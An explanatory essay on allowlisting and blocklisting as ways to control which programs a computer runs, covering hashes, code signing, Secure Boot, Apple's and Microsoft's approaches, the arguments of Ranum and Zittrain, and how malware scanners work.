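# Allowlisting and blocklisting: two ways to restrict what a computer runs

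## How a computer decides whether to run a program

An ordinary computer carries out whatever instructions someone puts into its memory, but the people responsible for it often want to limit what it runs. A bank wants its cashiers' machines to run the bank's own software and little else, and almost everybody wants to keep out programs that steal passwords. The two basic ways to set such a limit are allowlists and blocklists, which older writing calls whitelists and blacklists. An allowlist names the programs, or the makers of programs, that may run, and the computer refuses everything else. A phone that installs programs only from its maker's store relies on an allowlist. A blocklist names or describes the programs that may not run, and the computer permits everything else. Antivirus software on a desktop computer relies on a blocklist.

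An allowlist and a blocklist may agree about every program that anyone has examined, but they differ on programs that nobody has examined, such as new ones. A system that uses an allowlist refuses to run these programs, which is called default deny, while a system that uses a blocklist runs them, which is called default permit. Much of the dispute between supporters of the two designs is about this difference. It is easier to follow with some knowledge of how a computer starts a program and how it tells one program from another.

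### One machine, any program

A music box plays only the tune its maker set the pins for, but a digital computer can be given a new job by changing the instructions stored in it. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, divided the computer into a store that holds information, an executive unit that performs single operations such as a multiplication, and a control that makes the machine follow its instructions in the right order. The store also holds the instructions, as numbers. In Turing's example, 6809430217 is an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in position 4302. The last two digits, 17, specify the operation. The same digits could also be an account balance, and nothing in them marks them as an instruction.

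Turing concluded that, speed aside, one digital computer with enough storage can carry out any computing process if it is suitably programmed, so nobody needs to design a new machine for each process. This means a computer that can do the payroll can also run a virus, and nothing in the hardware naturally separates the two. Any limit has to come from an extra step, usually a check the computer performs before it starts a program.

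He argued that a digital computer, given the table of rules for another machine, can work out what that machine would do. An interpreter does something similar: it is a program that reads other files and carries out the instructions in them. Web browsers contain interpreters to run the JavaScript in web pages, and some spreadsheet programs contain them to run macros. Interpreters make it harder to control what runs by keeping a list of programs, because the operating system starts only the browser, which then reads the script as a file. *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, a handbook by Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that some control software can permit or block individual scripts, while other products can only permit or block a whole class of them. Blocking the class generally means blocking the interpreter,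 so it doesn't work for an office that needs that interpreter.

### Telling one program from another

The computer also needs a way to check that the file about to run is the one on the list. A file's name is not enough because, as Sedgewick and colleagues point out, an attacker can give a harmful file the same name and length as a common harmless one. Approving everything in a certain folder works only if nobody but the administrators can put files there. For these reasons, Sedgewick and colleagues favour two stronger identifiers, the hash and the digital signature.

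A hash is a short number computed from the contents of a file. The algorithms in NIST's standard for secure hashing produce hashes of between 160 and 512 bits. With these algorithms, nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a given hash or find two files that share one. Any change to a file, even of a single character, will almost certainly change its hash, so a computer can compare two hashes instead of two whole programs. When a maker repairs a fault in a program, the repaired version has a new hash, and a computer that uses an allowlist of hashes will refuse to run it until someone adds that hash to the list. The faulty version stays approved until someone removes its hash.

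A digital signature ties a program to whoever signed it. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that anyone can have. The signer computes the signature from the program's hash and the private key. Any machine with the public key can then check that the signature matches the program, but the public key can't be used to create one. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, digital signatures are used to detect unauthorized changes and to authenticate the signer, and they can also serve as evidence to a third party. Signing programs this way is called code signing.

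The machine still needs a way to confirm whose public key it is using. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes the usual method. The signer sends the public key to a certification authority, an organisation that confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to that signer. The machine accepts the authority's certificates because it already holds a "trust anchor", generally another certificate, in protected storage. The reliability of the check therefore depends on how the anchor was installed and who can replace it.

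A valid signature does not show that a program is harmless. Cooper and colleagues list the theft of a private key and the signing of malicious code among the threats to code signing, and in both cases the signature passes the check. An allowlist of signers is still attractive because it needs no new entry when a maker fixes a program. However, it also allows everything else the maker has signed, including old versions with known faults.

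When an approval turns out to be a mistake, the list-keeper can revoke it, and machines stop trusting the program or the signer. This is difficult because the news has to reach every machine, and a copy may already be running. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the same difficulty with access to files in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Letting a user carry on until finished may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may seriously damage the work. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because someone must correct the stored result whenever the permission changes.

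### From the power switch to the program

A check on programs does little good if a harmful program can start first and switch it off. Computer makers therefore begin checking before the operating system loads. On a Windows PC, the processor first runs the firmware, a program stored on the main board. Microsoft describes an industry standard, Secure Boot, under which the firmware holds a database of the signers and hashes it may accept and checks each piece of start-up software against it. This includes the boot loader, the small program that finds and loads the operating system. If there is a problem with the Windows boot loader, the firmware tries a backup copy, and if that also fails, it starts the manufacturer's repair procedure.

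The boot loader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which all other programs reach the hardware. This stage also includes signature checks, and a component that fails does not load, according to Microsoft's *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance*. The antivirus software's early driver starts next. It must carry a special signature from Microsoft, as Microsoft's *Windows 8* documentation explains, and it starts before all other drivers so that it can examine them. The kernel then loads the other drivers and starts the programs that the user sees.

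In this sequence, which engineers call a chain of trust, each stage checks the next before handing over control. Nothing checks the first stage, so it has to be trusted without a check. On an iPhone, the first stage is code that Apple builds into the chip during manufacture and that nobody can change afterwards. Apple calls this code "implicitly trusted". It contains the Apple public key that it uses to check the boot loader. A chain of trust can also enforce rules that the maker didn't set. Apple notes that on a Mac with its own chips, the start-up check also covers security policies set by the machine's authorized users.

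Signature checks protect the machine on which they run. Someone elsewhere may also want to know what software that machine has loaded, but a corrupted machine can give a false answer when asked. Attestation is a signed report, typically from a chip, stating what software the machine has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Start-up code in read-only memory measures the boot loader, in practice by taking its hash, and either signs the result or stores it where the boot loader cannot alter it. The boot loader then measures the kernel and signs that result. A verifier compares both results with reference values for known-good software, and the verdict goes to whoever needs it, such as a bank deciding whether to transact with the machine.

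Each layer measures the next before the next one starts, because a program that measured itself could report false results. The report covers only what has been measured, which in this example is the boot loader and the kernel. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the kernel would have to measure an application before the evidence could include it. Attestation supplies a record that someone else may act on, but it does not itself stop any program from running.

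### A program that nobody has judged

Suppose a museum clerk writes a small program to rename photographs and emails it to a colleague, who opens it. The clerk has not digitally signed the program, and it is not on any list of approved or harmful programs. Sedgewick and colleagues call the set of such items a graylist. Someone needs more information before moving them to either of the other lists.

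If the colleague's computer enforces an allowlist, the control software intercepts the launch, computes the file's hash and looks for it among the approved hashes. It finds no match, then looks for a signature by an approved maker and finds none, so it blocks the program before any of the clerk's instructions run. The colleague sees a message and can ask an administrator to look at the program and add its hash to the list.

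On a computer with a scanner, the scanner may compute the same hash, but it compares it with the hashes of known harmful files. It may also search the file for sequences of instructions that occur in known harmful programs, and keep monitoring the program after it starts. The clerk's program matches nothing, so it renames the photographs and the colleague never learns that there was a check. An entirely new kind of password-stealing program could have passed the same checks. The US National Security Agency, in its *Application Whitelisting Trifold*, a factsheet for administrators, calls blocking every known harmful sample reactive and says it gives no protection against unknown ones.

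Changing a single byte of a file gives it a new hash, so it no longer matches its entry on a list of hashes. With an allowlist, this stops an approved program from running, while with a blocklist it lets a forbidden program run again. Scanners therefore cannot rely on exact hashes and need broader descriptions of what is harmful, which may also fit harmless programs. There are mathematical proofs about how good any such description can be.

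The two designs can otherwise be nearly identical. Sedgewick and colleagues describe control software that offers both as settings of a single product. Every enforcing mode blocks items on the blocklist and runs items on the allowlist. If an item is on neither list, one mode blocks it, another prompts the user or the administrator for a decision, and a third lets it run. An audit mode runs everything and keeps a log, so that an organisation can see what it would have blocked before it starts blocking.

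Saltzer and Schroeder described this choice early and clearly in a 1975 paper about who should have access to which information on shared computers. They counted executing a file as a program as one kind of access. One of their eight design principles, which they call fail-safe defaults, came from E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They reasoned that the designers of a large system will not have thought properly about every object, and that refusing access is safer for the objects they neglected.

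Their other reason concerns mistakes in the mechanism itself. A system that gives explicit permission tends to refuse access when it has a mistake, and someone who cannot access a file will soon complain. A mistake in a system that explicitly excludes tends to allow access instead, which may go unnoticed in normal use because nobody complains.

This argument is good but limited. It describes how errors tend to turn out, and an allowlist can also fail quietly. If a reviewer approves a harmful program by mistake, that program runs and nobody complains. The argument also treats refusal as the safe result, which is reasonable when the danger is that someone reads or alters information. But Saltzer and Schroeder count preventing an authorized user from reaching information as a third kind of security violation, and a hospital whose new software will not start has suffered something similar, even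 without an intruder. They also regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

### Counting the two kinds of error

A computer can make two kinds of error when it decides whether to run a program. It can stop a permitted program, which is a false positive, or let a forbidden one run, which is a false negative. Some invented numbers show how the designs trade one error for the other.

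Imagine 1,000 programs, of which 10 are harmful and the other 990 should run. Reviewers have judged 900 of them, all correctly, and put 894 on the allowlist and 6 on the blocklist. The other 100 are on neither list, and 4 of them are harmful. The last row of the table also assumes a user who accepts 80 of the 96 harmless unknown programs and 3 of the 4 harmful ones.

| Treatment of the 100 unknown programs | Programs that run | False positives | False negatives |
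|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse them (allowlist, default deny) | 894 | 96 | 0 |
| Run them (blocklist, default permit) | 994 | 0 | 4 |
| Ask the user about each | 977 | 16 | 3 |

Neither design makes errors on the 900 judged programs, so the whole difference comes from the 100 unknown ones. The allowlist wrongly refuses 96 harmless programs, while the blocklist lets 4 harmful ones through, so the allowlist is better if one harmful program does more damage than 24 wrong refusals. Let *q* be the share of unknown programs that are harmful, *h* the damage from letting one through, and *r* the damage from wrongly refusing a harmless one. The allowlist does less damage when *qh* is greater than (1 − *q*)*r*. The value of *r* is small for a bank whose staff use the same dozen programs every day, and large for a university department whose members write their own. Attackers have some control over *q*,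 since they can keep producing harmful programs that no list yet contains.

Real lists contain mistakes, so both zeros in the table would be higher in practice. If the reviewers had wrongly approved one of the 6 known harmful programs, the allowlist would have a false negative. If the scanner's descriptions matched one harmless program in a hundred, the blocklist would have about 10 false positives.

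Most real systems mix the two designs. Secure Boot firmware keeps an allowlist of acceptable signers and hashes and a blocklist of revoked ones. If a hash appears in both, Microsoft specifies that the revocation takes precedence. The firmware can therefore accept a signer's programs in general but refuse a bad one, and it still blocks unknown boot loaders. The same PC may then rely on a scanner for ordinary programs, so it denies by default during startup and permits by default once the user is at work. The scanner itself needs Microsoft's signature to start early. Apple's notarization combines the two designs in a different order. Apple scans software from outside its store for harmful content, then issues a ticket that Macs check for.

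## The case for running only approved software

People who favour allowlists usually start by arguing that an organisation needs only a few programs, most of which somebody there already knows, while the number of harmful programs is endless and attackers write new ones every day. On this view, a list of approved programs is easier to maintain than a list of harmful ones, and it also keeps out harmful programs that nobody has discovered yet.

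### Thirty programs against 75,000

Marcus Ranum, who had written a firewall product in 1994, argued for allowlisting in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). He regularly ran about 15 applications and used another 20 or 30 every couple of months, while a typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses. He thought it silly to track 75,000 bad things when "even a simpleton" could track 30 good ones.

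Ranum's list of dumb ideas begins with "default permit", followed by "enumerating badness", his name for listing everything harmful. He traced this habit to the early days of computer security, when there were about 15 well-known ways to break into a network and an administrator could consider and block each one. By his account, bad programs began to vastly outnumber good ones around 1992, and by 2005 some industry analysts were counting between 200 and 700 new threats a month, so a defender who lists them is always catching up. By Ranum's test, a system has this flaw if it needs regular updates describing new threats or has let through a worm that was new to it.

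Ranum supported the argument with two cases from his own work. A client with an online banking site wanted the device that distributed its web traffic to block known attacks. Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed address on the site and divert all other requests, and he reports that the site has held up well. He had also written software that read his firewall's logs and alerted the administrator to trouble. His first version looked for entries he knew to be bad. The next version discarded entries he knew to be uninteresting and kept the rest, and it found errors he would never have thought to look for.

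These are an advocate's recollections, and nobody ran a second banking site on the other principle for comparison. But the log software illustrates an advantage that the numbers don't measure. Someone who knows what is normal on a system will notice anything unusual, including things no one has thought to describe.

Ranum compared the number of good programs on one computer with the number of bad programs in the world. That is reasonable for an organisation, which only has to list its own software. Apple and Microsoft serve everybody, so for them the fair comparison is between all the world's good programs and all its bad ones. Ranum believed there were dozens or hundreds of bad programs for every good one, but he cited no evidence.

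An application also has more than one file, and its files change. Suppose each of Ranum's 30 applications has 100 files and its maker replaces half of them every month. An allowlist of hashes would then need 30 × 50 × 12 = 18,000 new entries a year. The analysts' figures imply 2,400 to 8,400 new threats a year, so on these assumptions the allowlist would grow faster than a blocklist.

The argument still holds because an allowlist's entries are easy to find, which matters more than how many there are. The makers of good programs want to be on the list. They announce their updates and often sign them, so an approver can learn of all 18,000 changes without hunting for them. Attackers, by contrast, hide their programs and keep altering them so that no list will describe them.

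Executives often told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every application on them. He replied that a chief technology officer who has no idea what the technology is doing cannot plan for capacity or disasters either. He may be right, but his reply doesn't help the executive identify the applications. Ranum also admitted that operating systems of the time offered almost no help. He had tried the control built into Windows XP Professional and thought it was poor and designed mainly for listing bad programs. Ten years later, in a handbook for NIST, Sedgewick and colleagues could advise organisations to look first at the allowlisting tools already in their operating systems, because these cost little extra and are relatively easy to manage.

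### Choosing how to identify a program

An organisation that accepts the argument still has to write the list. Sedgewick and colleagues discuss five file properties that an entry can record, each of which needs different maintenance and can fail in a different way.

| What the entry records | Upkeep | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Folder path | Low, because new files in the folder need no new entry | Any harmful file in the folder runs, unless only administrators can write there |
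| File name | Low, because a name usually survives an update | An infected file keeps its name, and an attacker can copy an approved one |
| File size | A new entry whenever an update changes the length | An attacker can make a harmful file the same length |
| Publisher, checked by signature | A new entry only for a new publisher or a new key | Everything the publisher has signed will run, including old versions with known faults |
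| Hash | A new entry for every new version, and removal of the old one | A late entry blocks a good update, and a forgotten one keeps a faulty version running |

In 2015 an organisation could not rely on publishers' signatures alone, because many files still had none. A list of trusted publishers also doesn't suit an organisation that trusts a software company but wants only some of its products. It can add its own signature to the products it wants, so that its machines run only programs that carry both signatures.

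Sedgewick and colleagues consider using signatures and hashes together the most accurate choice. When a software maker releases a repaired version of a program, the organisation checks the maker's signature to confirm that the version is genuine, then adds its hash to the list. They warn that this work can be a heavy burden.

An organisation can create its initial allowlist in two ways. It can buy information about known good applications from a vendor and add its own programs, or it can scan a clean machine, meaning a freshly built one that no ordinary user has touched, and approve everything on it. If the machine is not clean, the scan may put malware on the allowlist, and the control software will then let it run.

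Most products offer shortcuts for keeping the allowlist current. An administrator can name the program that installs updates as a "trusted updater", and the product then automatically approves every file that this program adds or changes. Administrators can give the same status to certain publishers, users or network locations. Some products also use a reputation service, which assesses whether a publisher or other source generally supplies harmless software. These shortcuts save a lot of work because a reviewer doesn't have to approve each file, but an attacker who takes over a trusted updater can approve any program.

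### Introducing the list gradually

An organisation that switched on a new allowlist everywhere at once would probably discover which programs it had forgotten to include when people could not do their work. Sedgewick and colleagues therefore recommend a phased rollout. The organisation first decides which machines and kinds of file need control, then designs the system and tries it on test machines. It then installs the software on a few working machines before installing it on the rest.

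The software should begin in audit mode, which logs programs but blocks none. This also gives Ranum's executives a practical answer, because nobody has to know every application in advance if a few weeks of logs will show most of them. The logs will miss a program the accounts department uses once a year, and they will include any malware that was already running, so someone has to review the logs before turning them into an allowlist. Sedgewick and colleagues advise scanning each machine for malware beforehand and rebuilding it if necessary.

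Software updates are an important part of the test. A product may be unsuitable if administrators have to turn it off to install security updates, because the machines would have no protection during each update. Users also commonly discover the control software and disable it, so many products run invisibly.

Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend allowlists for high-risk machines on which security matters more than convenience. They consider allowlists generally impractical in homes and small offices, where nobody manages the machines centrally, and on phones whose users install whatever they like. A company with centrally managed computers falls between these cases and should weigh the protection against the disruption. It will also need dedicated staff to run the system, much as it would for antivirus software.

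Industrial control systems, such as those that run a power station, are a difficult case for allowlisting. They run a small, stable set of programs, so the list is short. But they have to keep working even during an attack, and an allowlist can block a harmless program by mistake, which could do more harm there than in an office.

Sedgewick and colleagues argue, without giving measurements, that allowlists can be significantly more effective than conventional antivirus software against unknown malware, because attackers increasingly tailor their programs to particular targets. When an attacker writes a program for a single victim, an antivirus company has no earlier victim to get a sample from, but an allowlist can block the program without one.

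### A requirement for Australian government bodies

The Australian government requires many of its own organisations to use allowlists. The Australian Signals Directorate, its signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, publishes eight basic defences called the Essential Eight. They include application control, which is the agency's term for allowlisting, as well as regular backups and prompt security updates. The Directorate grades how thoroughly an organisation applies them in "maturity levels", designed around attackers of increasing skill. According to the Directorate's *Application control* guidance, the government's own organisations must reach Level Two if its security policy covers them.

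The March 2023 version of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight Maturity Model to ISM Mapping* (2019) gives the rule for that level. On workstations and internet-facing servers, the organisation must restrict executables, software libraries, scripts, installers, compiled HTML, HTML applications and control panel applets to a set it has approved. It must also log what the control allows and blocks.

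An allowlist can cover scripts and libraries as well as applications. Someone who cannot start an unapproved program may try to do the same work with a script that an approved interpreter will run, or with a library that an approved program will load. Covering these files closes some of those routes, but it also gives the organisation many more things to approve.

The evidence behind the Essential Eight is mostly the Australian Signals Directorate's own experience. *The Essential Eight*, a page from Airlock Digital, which sells application control, lists the sources as the Directorate's threat intelligence, its responses to incidents, its penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and its work helping organisations adopt the measures. The Directorate's judgement deserves weight because it investigates break-ins across a whole country and so is well placed to see how attackers get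 in. But its experience does not show how many attacks application control stops without the other seven defences, and outsiders cannot check it as they could a published trial. The Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* makes the fairly modest claim that the eight together can help against most cyber threats, but not all.

The agency also keeps revising the model because attackers continually change their methods to defeat organisations' defences (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). The Australian experience suggests that default deny doesn't end the arms race with attackers, which Ranum regarded as a symptom of default permit. Attackers who cannot run their own programs look for ways to misuse approved ones, and defenders have to adapt.

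### How an iPhone checks its programs

Apple built an allowlist into every iPhone, and the owner cannot simply switch it off. Outside the European Union, apps must come from the App Store. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* explains that App Store developers must identify themselves and that every app there must pass both automated and human review. All executable code must also be signed with a certificate issued by Apple. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* describes this as extending the chain of trust from the operating system to apps. The signing rule covers Apple's own apps, such as Mail and Safari, as well as third-party apps.

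*All About Code Signing*, a technical description of Apple's format, explains that the signer computes a hash for each page of the program. Pages are the fixed-size blocks in which a computer manages its memory. The signer also hashes the program's accompanying files and its entitlements, which are special permissions such as access to a protected feature. A single signature covers all of these hashes.

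Mintlify's *Code signing* lists, in order, the checks the phone makes when the user opens the app. The phone first confirms that the signer's certificate leads back to Apple's root certificate, the one at the top of the chain. An app from outside the App Store, such as a test version, also needs a provisioning profile, a file that can name the individual phones allowed to run it. The phone checks that this profile has not expired, names this phone, and matches the certificate. Then it compares the hashes of the program's pages with the signed ones.

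The checks continue while the app runs. The phone loads pages of the program into memory as it needs them and checks each executable page as it loads. If somebody has altered a page since installation, its hash no longer matches. This is stricter than most company allowlisting products, which, as Sedgewick and colleagues note, deal only with files in storage and do not ensure that they stay unaltered in memory.

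A program could still try to write new instructions into memory and run them. Nobody has signed those instructions, so there is no hash to compare. iPhones prevent this with a processor feature called Execute Never, which marks pages of memory as holding data, not instructions. According to Apple, an app can get a page that is both writable and executable only if the kernel confirms that the app has the "dynamic code-signing" entitlement, which Apple keeps for itself. Even then, the app can make only one request for such a page.

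This restriction makes some useful software slower. An interpreter can often run a script much faster by translating it into machine instructions while the script runs, a technique called just-in-time compilation. An app without the entitlement cannot do this, though it can still carry out the script one step at a time. The page checks then cover only the signed interpreter, not the script, so the phone needs other safeguards against a harmful script.

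Attackers can also misuse approved instructions directly. In a return-to-libc attack, the attacker manipulates memory addresses so that a faulty program jumps to pieces of the system's own libraries, in an order that serves the attack. Signature checks don't stop this, because every instruction that runs belongs to signed code, and a signature only shows that the code is what Apple accepted. Apple therefore has to add a separate protection. It places the libraries at random positions in memory, which makes the attack harder because the attacker doesn't know where to jump.

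### How a Mac checks software from elsewhere

A Mac's owner can install software from outside Apple's store, so Apple cannot rely on the store's reviewers to examine everything. Apple uses notarization for outside software. The developer signs the program and turns on the hardened runtime, which protects the program against tampering while it runs. The developer then submits it to Apple, as Swiftly Detecting's *How does Gatekeeper know if an executable is Notarized* describes.

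Apple scans the developer's program for dangerous code. If the program passes, Apple issues a ticket and keeps a record on its servers, according to Twocanoes' *Apple ramps up fight against malware with notarization stapling and hardening*. The developer can attach the ticket to the program, which Apple calls stapling, so that a Mac can find it without an internet connection. If the ticket isn't attached, the Mac looks it up online.

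When somebody first opens the program, macOS's Gatekeeper feature verifies the developer's identity, checks whether Apple has revoked the certificate, and looks for the ticket. If a check fails, the Mac blocks the program. The user can override the block, but Cyber Security News reports that Apple made this harder in macOS Sequoia. Before then, the user could hold down the Control key, click on the program and choose to open it. Now the user has to approve it in the Privacy & Security settings.

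Apple can also withdraw its approval. *macOS Security Features*, a guide from Kandji, which sells software for managing Apple devices, explains that when Apple discovers new malware, it may revoke the developer's certificate and issue a revocation ticket for the program. Macs also have a built-in scanner, XProtect, which blocks code that matches Apple's descriptions of malware, and they check for new descriptions every day.

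At launch, notarization works as an allowlist. A program from outside the store does not run without a ticket unless the user overrides the block. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* treats notarization as separate from signing, and a ticket means only that Apple's scanner found no known malware. Apple therefore uses a blocklist to build the allowlist. A new kind of malware can get a ticket for the same reason it could pass a scanner on the user's own Mac, which is that the scanner does not recognize it. Attackers have obtained tickets for malware.

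Notarization still has an advantage over an ordinary scanner, because an attacker has to send a harmful program to Apple under a developer account before it reaches the first victim. An attacker who faces an antivirus product can buy a copy and test the program against it in private until nothing triggers an alarm. Once someone reports a notarized program, Apple can withdraw its approval and stop trusting anything else signed with the same certificate, so the attacker needs a new account. This makes an attack more expensive and can shorten it, but it does not help the people who opened the program before anyone reported it. Apple's *Mac app security enhancements* allows for such failures by describing three layers of defence: one that tries to stop malware from ever launching, one that blocks it on customers' machines, and one that cleans up after it has run.

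### Windows and the signed-software plan

Windows has traditionally run unsigned programs, and many people rely on old or home-made ones. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026), Microsoft announced a planned Windows Baseline Security Mode, under which Windows would move toward running only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default. Users and administrators could still make exceptions for particular apps, and developers could check whether the protection was on and whether anyone had granted an exception.

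This would be an allowlist of signers that the owner can override. Requiring a proper signature is also less strict than Apple's notarization, since a signature identifies the signer but does not imply that anyone has examined the program. Microsoft promised in the same announcement to preserve the freedom to install any app, which it can do only if exceptions remain easy to make.

Microsoft has so far delivered the parts of the plan that concern the core of the system. On 17 November 2026 it released a preview of Windows baseline protection to members of its testing programme, and it plans a general release in 2027. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) lists eight requirements, including Secure Boot, a security processor, signed drivers and protection against drivers with known weaknesses. All eight concern the start-up process, the kernel, the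 drivers or the hardware. None restricts ordinary applications, so a PC can meet all eight and still run an unsigned program from the internet.

The preview does make it easier to find out how a PC is set up. The PC checks the eight requirements when it starts and reports a single yes or no, with yes meaning that all eight are in force. An app can request this result, a list of what is missing, or an attestation that someone elsewhere can verify. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) points out that none of the eight protections is new and that each developer will decide what to do about a PC that fails. Adobe and the exam software company Schoolyear are among the testers, none of which has announced plans to lock anyone out. But such a check could give owners a strong reason not to use the freedom that Microsoft promised, because they might be unable to play a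 game or sit an exam on a PC with a protection switched off.

Since October 2026, Microsoft has also been using Windows updates to turn on memory integrity, one of the eight protections, on more of the PCs that can support it. Memory integrity allows only trusted code and drivers to run in the kernel. Help Net Security's *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026* reports that the updates leave it off wherever a user or administrator has already disabled it.

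For ordinary applications, Windows offers an optional feature called Smart App Control. It uses code signatures and information from Microsoft's cloud service to judge whether an app is trustworthy, and blocks untrusted apps before they start. At first it could be used only on a fresh installation of Windows 11, which excluded most existing users. Microsoft began to relax this restriction in January 2026, and by August users could turn the feature on in an existing system, according to the Chinese technology report *限制解除！Windows 11独有性能提升功能全员可用* (快科技, 2026). Microsoft also promotes it as faster than traditional antivirus software because it does not have to keep scanning active files. This is an advantage of checking programs before they start, especially on a cheap PC.

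### What an approver has to keep doing

Maintaining an allowlist is a permanent job, whether a company's administrators or Apple does it, and updates are the largest part of the work. An approver who is slow to list a security fix delays the fix and leaves the faulty version approved. Sedgewick and colleagues expect organisations to automate most of this work, but they want administrators to be ready to correct the list by hand at short notice. Someone also has to review the programs that are on neither the allowlist nor the blocklist and decide where they belong.

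Supporters of allowlisting acknowledge that it costs money, but argue that an allowlist which needs a lot of maintenance may still be cheaper in the long run than an easier but weaker one, because it saves the cost of cleaning up after attacks. Whether it saves money in a particular organisation depends on how often attackers would otherwise have succeeded, which is hard to know in advance.

No list will suit every machine, so an approver also needs a way to make exceptions. A hospital laboratory's only analysis program might be ten years old and unsigned, and load scripts that the staff wrote. Blocking it would stop the laboratory's work, while exempting the whole department would leave a large gap in protection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* advises organisations to keep exceptions few and narrow, to document and formally approve each one, and to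 review regularly whether they still need it. It also recommends compensating controls, which are other protections that make up for the missing one. The hospital might approve the old program on one computer only and disconnect that computer from the internet. An organisation that handles exceptions this way may still meet the Directorate's standard.

Operating system makers leave many of these decisions to users. A Mac user can open a program that has no ticket, and Microsoft plans to let Windows users exempt particular apps. The companies then don't have to judge every unusual case, but users may know very little about the program and may just want the warning to go away. An attacker can also give users step-by-step instructions for making an exemption.

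The approver must also protect the private keys it uses to sign programs, since a thief could use them to approve harmful ones. A trusted updater needs equally careful protection, because an attacker who took control of it could do much the same.

Keys also need replacing when nothing has gone wrong, because certificates expire and older signing methods become less secure. In August 2026, *Microsoft guidance to prepare Windows 11 ecosystem for next-generation code signing* told software developers and administrators that they had to act because Microsoft was replacing expiring certificates, strengthening its signing algorithms and preparing for methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An approver has to plan such a change well ahead, since a machine that does not yet trust the new certificate may refuse good software signed with it.

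## The case for running everything except known bad software

People who favour blocklists argue that most programs nobody has judged are harmless and a few turn out to be very useful, but nobody can reliably pick out the useful ones beforehand. Under default permit, someone can write a program and send it to a friend, who can run it the same evening without asking a company or an administrator. Anyone who wants to stop the program has to find something wrong with it first.

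This also answers part of Ranum's argument. He already used his 30 good programs, so each had once been a new program that somebody had to be free to try.

### Useful programs that nobody planned

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain states this view most fully in *The Generative Internet* (2006). He calls a technology generative if it can produce "unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". How generative it is depends on how much effort it saves, how many uses people can adapt it to, how easily they can learn it, and how easily they can get hold of it and control it. A plough saves a lot of effort but is good for little except planting. Paper is more generative because people can write on it, fold it into a toy or wrap fish in it.

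An allowlist mainly reduces the last of these qualities, which Zittrain calls accessibility. The computer is as powerful as before, and someone with a new idea can still write the program, but they need an approver's consent before other people can use it.

Zittrain's best example is Trumpet Winsock. In the early 1990s Windows had no built-in way to connect to the internet, and no major software company was quick to supply one. Peter Tattam, who worked in the psychology department of the University of Tasmania, wrote Trumpet Winsock to make the connection. It became popular, and Microsoft later built the same function into Windows 95. Zittrain contrasts this with CompuServe, an online service where the company or its formal partners wrote every feature. CompuServe had almost two million subscribers by 1994, but its main functions had hardly changed since the early 1980s.

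An approver might have accepted Tattam's program, but Zittrain argues that companies are poor at predicting which new programs people will want. A company that sold adding machines, for example, could easily have missed the spreadsheet's other uses, which seem obvious now. Outsiders also write programs for reasons that a company doesn't have, such as fun or the need for a tool that they can't afford to commission. He adds that buyers tend to undervalue the freedom to run such programs, because they can see that a locked device is safer today but not which programs nobody will write for it.

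Zittrain explains well how approval could do damage that nobody notices, but not how much. He chose successful programs as his examples, and he could not count the programs that an approver would have stopped. The iPhone is an awkward case for him. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and outside developers have since written a great many apps for it, so an approval system with a low bar can leave a lot of room for invention. In *Dr. Generative* (2010), a review of Zittrain's later book on the subject, James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm accept his account of why generative technology matters. But they use the Apple II, his main good example, and the iPhone, his main bad one, to show both the strengths and the weaknesses of his argument.

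Zittrain thought that open PCs would survive only if somebody dealt with their security problems, and he suggested a PC with a "safe" mode and an "experimental" mode, with new programs running only in the experimental one. He was also wary of blocklists. Antivirus software updates itself automatically, so its maker can stop any program on millions of computers at once. DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, was illegal under US copyright law, and Zittrain pointed out that a government could press Microsoft or an antivirus company to treat it as a virus. Default permit therefore protects new programs only as long as the list-keeper bans programs because they are harmful, not because someone powerful dislikes them.

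### How a scanner judges a program

A computer that runs unknown programs needs some way to catch the harmful ones, and scanners now combine several methods. The one that needs the least computation is looking up the file's hash in a list of known harmful files. This almost never blocks a harmless program by mistake, but many attackers use a technique called polymorphism, automatically altering every copy so that each victim receives a file that does the same thing but has a different hash.

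The scanner can also search for a sequence of bytes that all the versions share. Attackers respond by packing the program, which means compressing or encrypting it and adding a little code that unpacks it in memory. The file on the disk then contains little that the scanner would recognise. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) describes how antivirus companies deal with this. The scanner can reverse some weak packing directly. Otherwise, it can run the program in an emulator, an imitation computer that isolates the program from the real one. Once the program has unpacked itself, the scanner searches the emulator's memory for the shared sequence.

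Rules about behaviour don't depend on how the file looks. The scanner watches programs as they run and steps in when one does something suspicious, such as encrypting hundreds of the user's documents within a minute. But a backup program may do much the same, and by the time the rule applies, a harmful program has already encrypted some documents.

A trial run in a sandbox avoids that damage. The antivirus company runs a copy of the program on an isolated machine, usually its own, and records what the program does. Some harmful programs try to detect the sandbox and avoid doing anything harmful while they are being observed. Li and colleagues found that malware makes unusually heavy use of Windows functions that check for a debugger, read the clock or pause the program. These functions can help malware detect an examination or wait until it ends.

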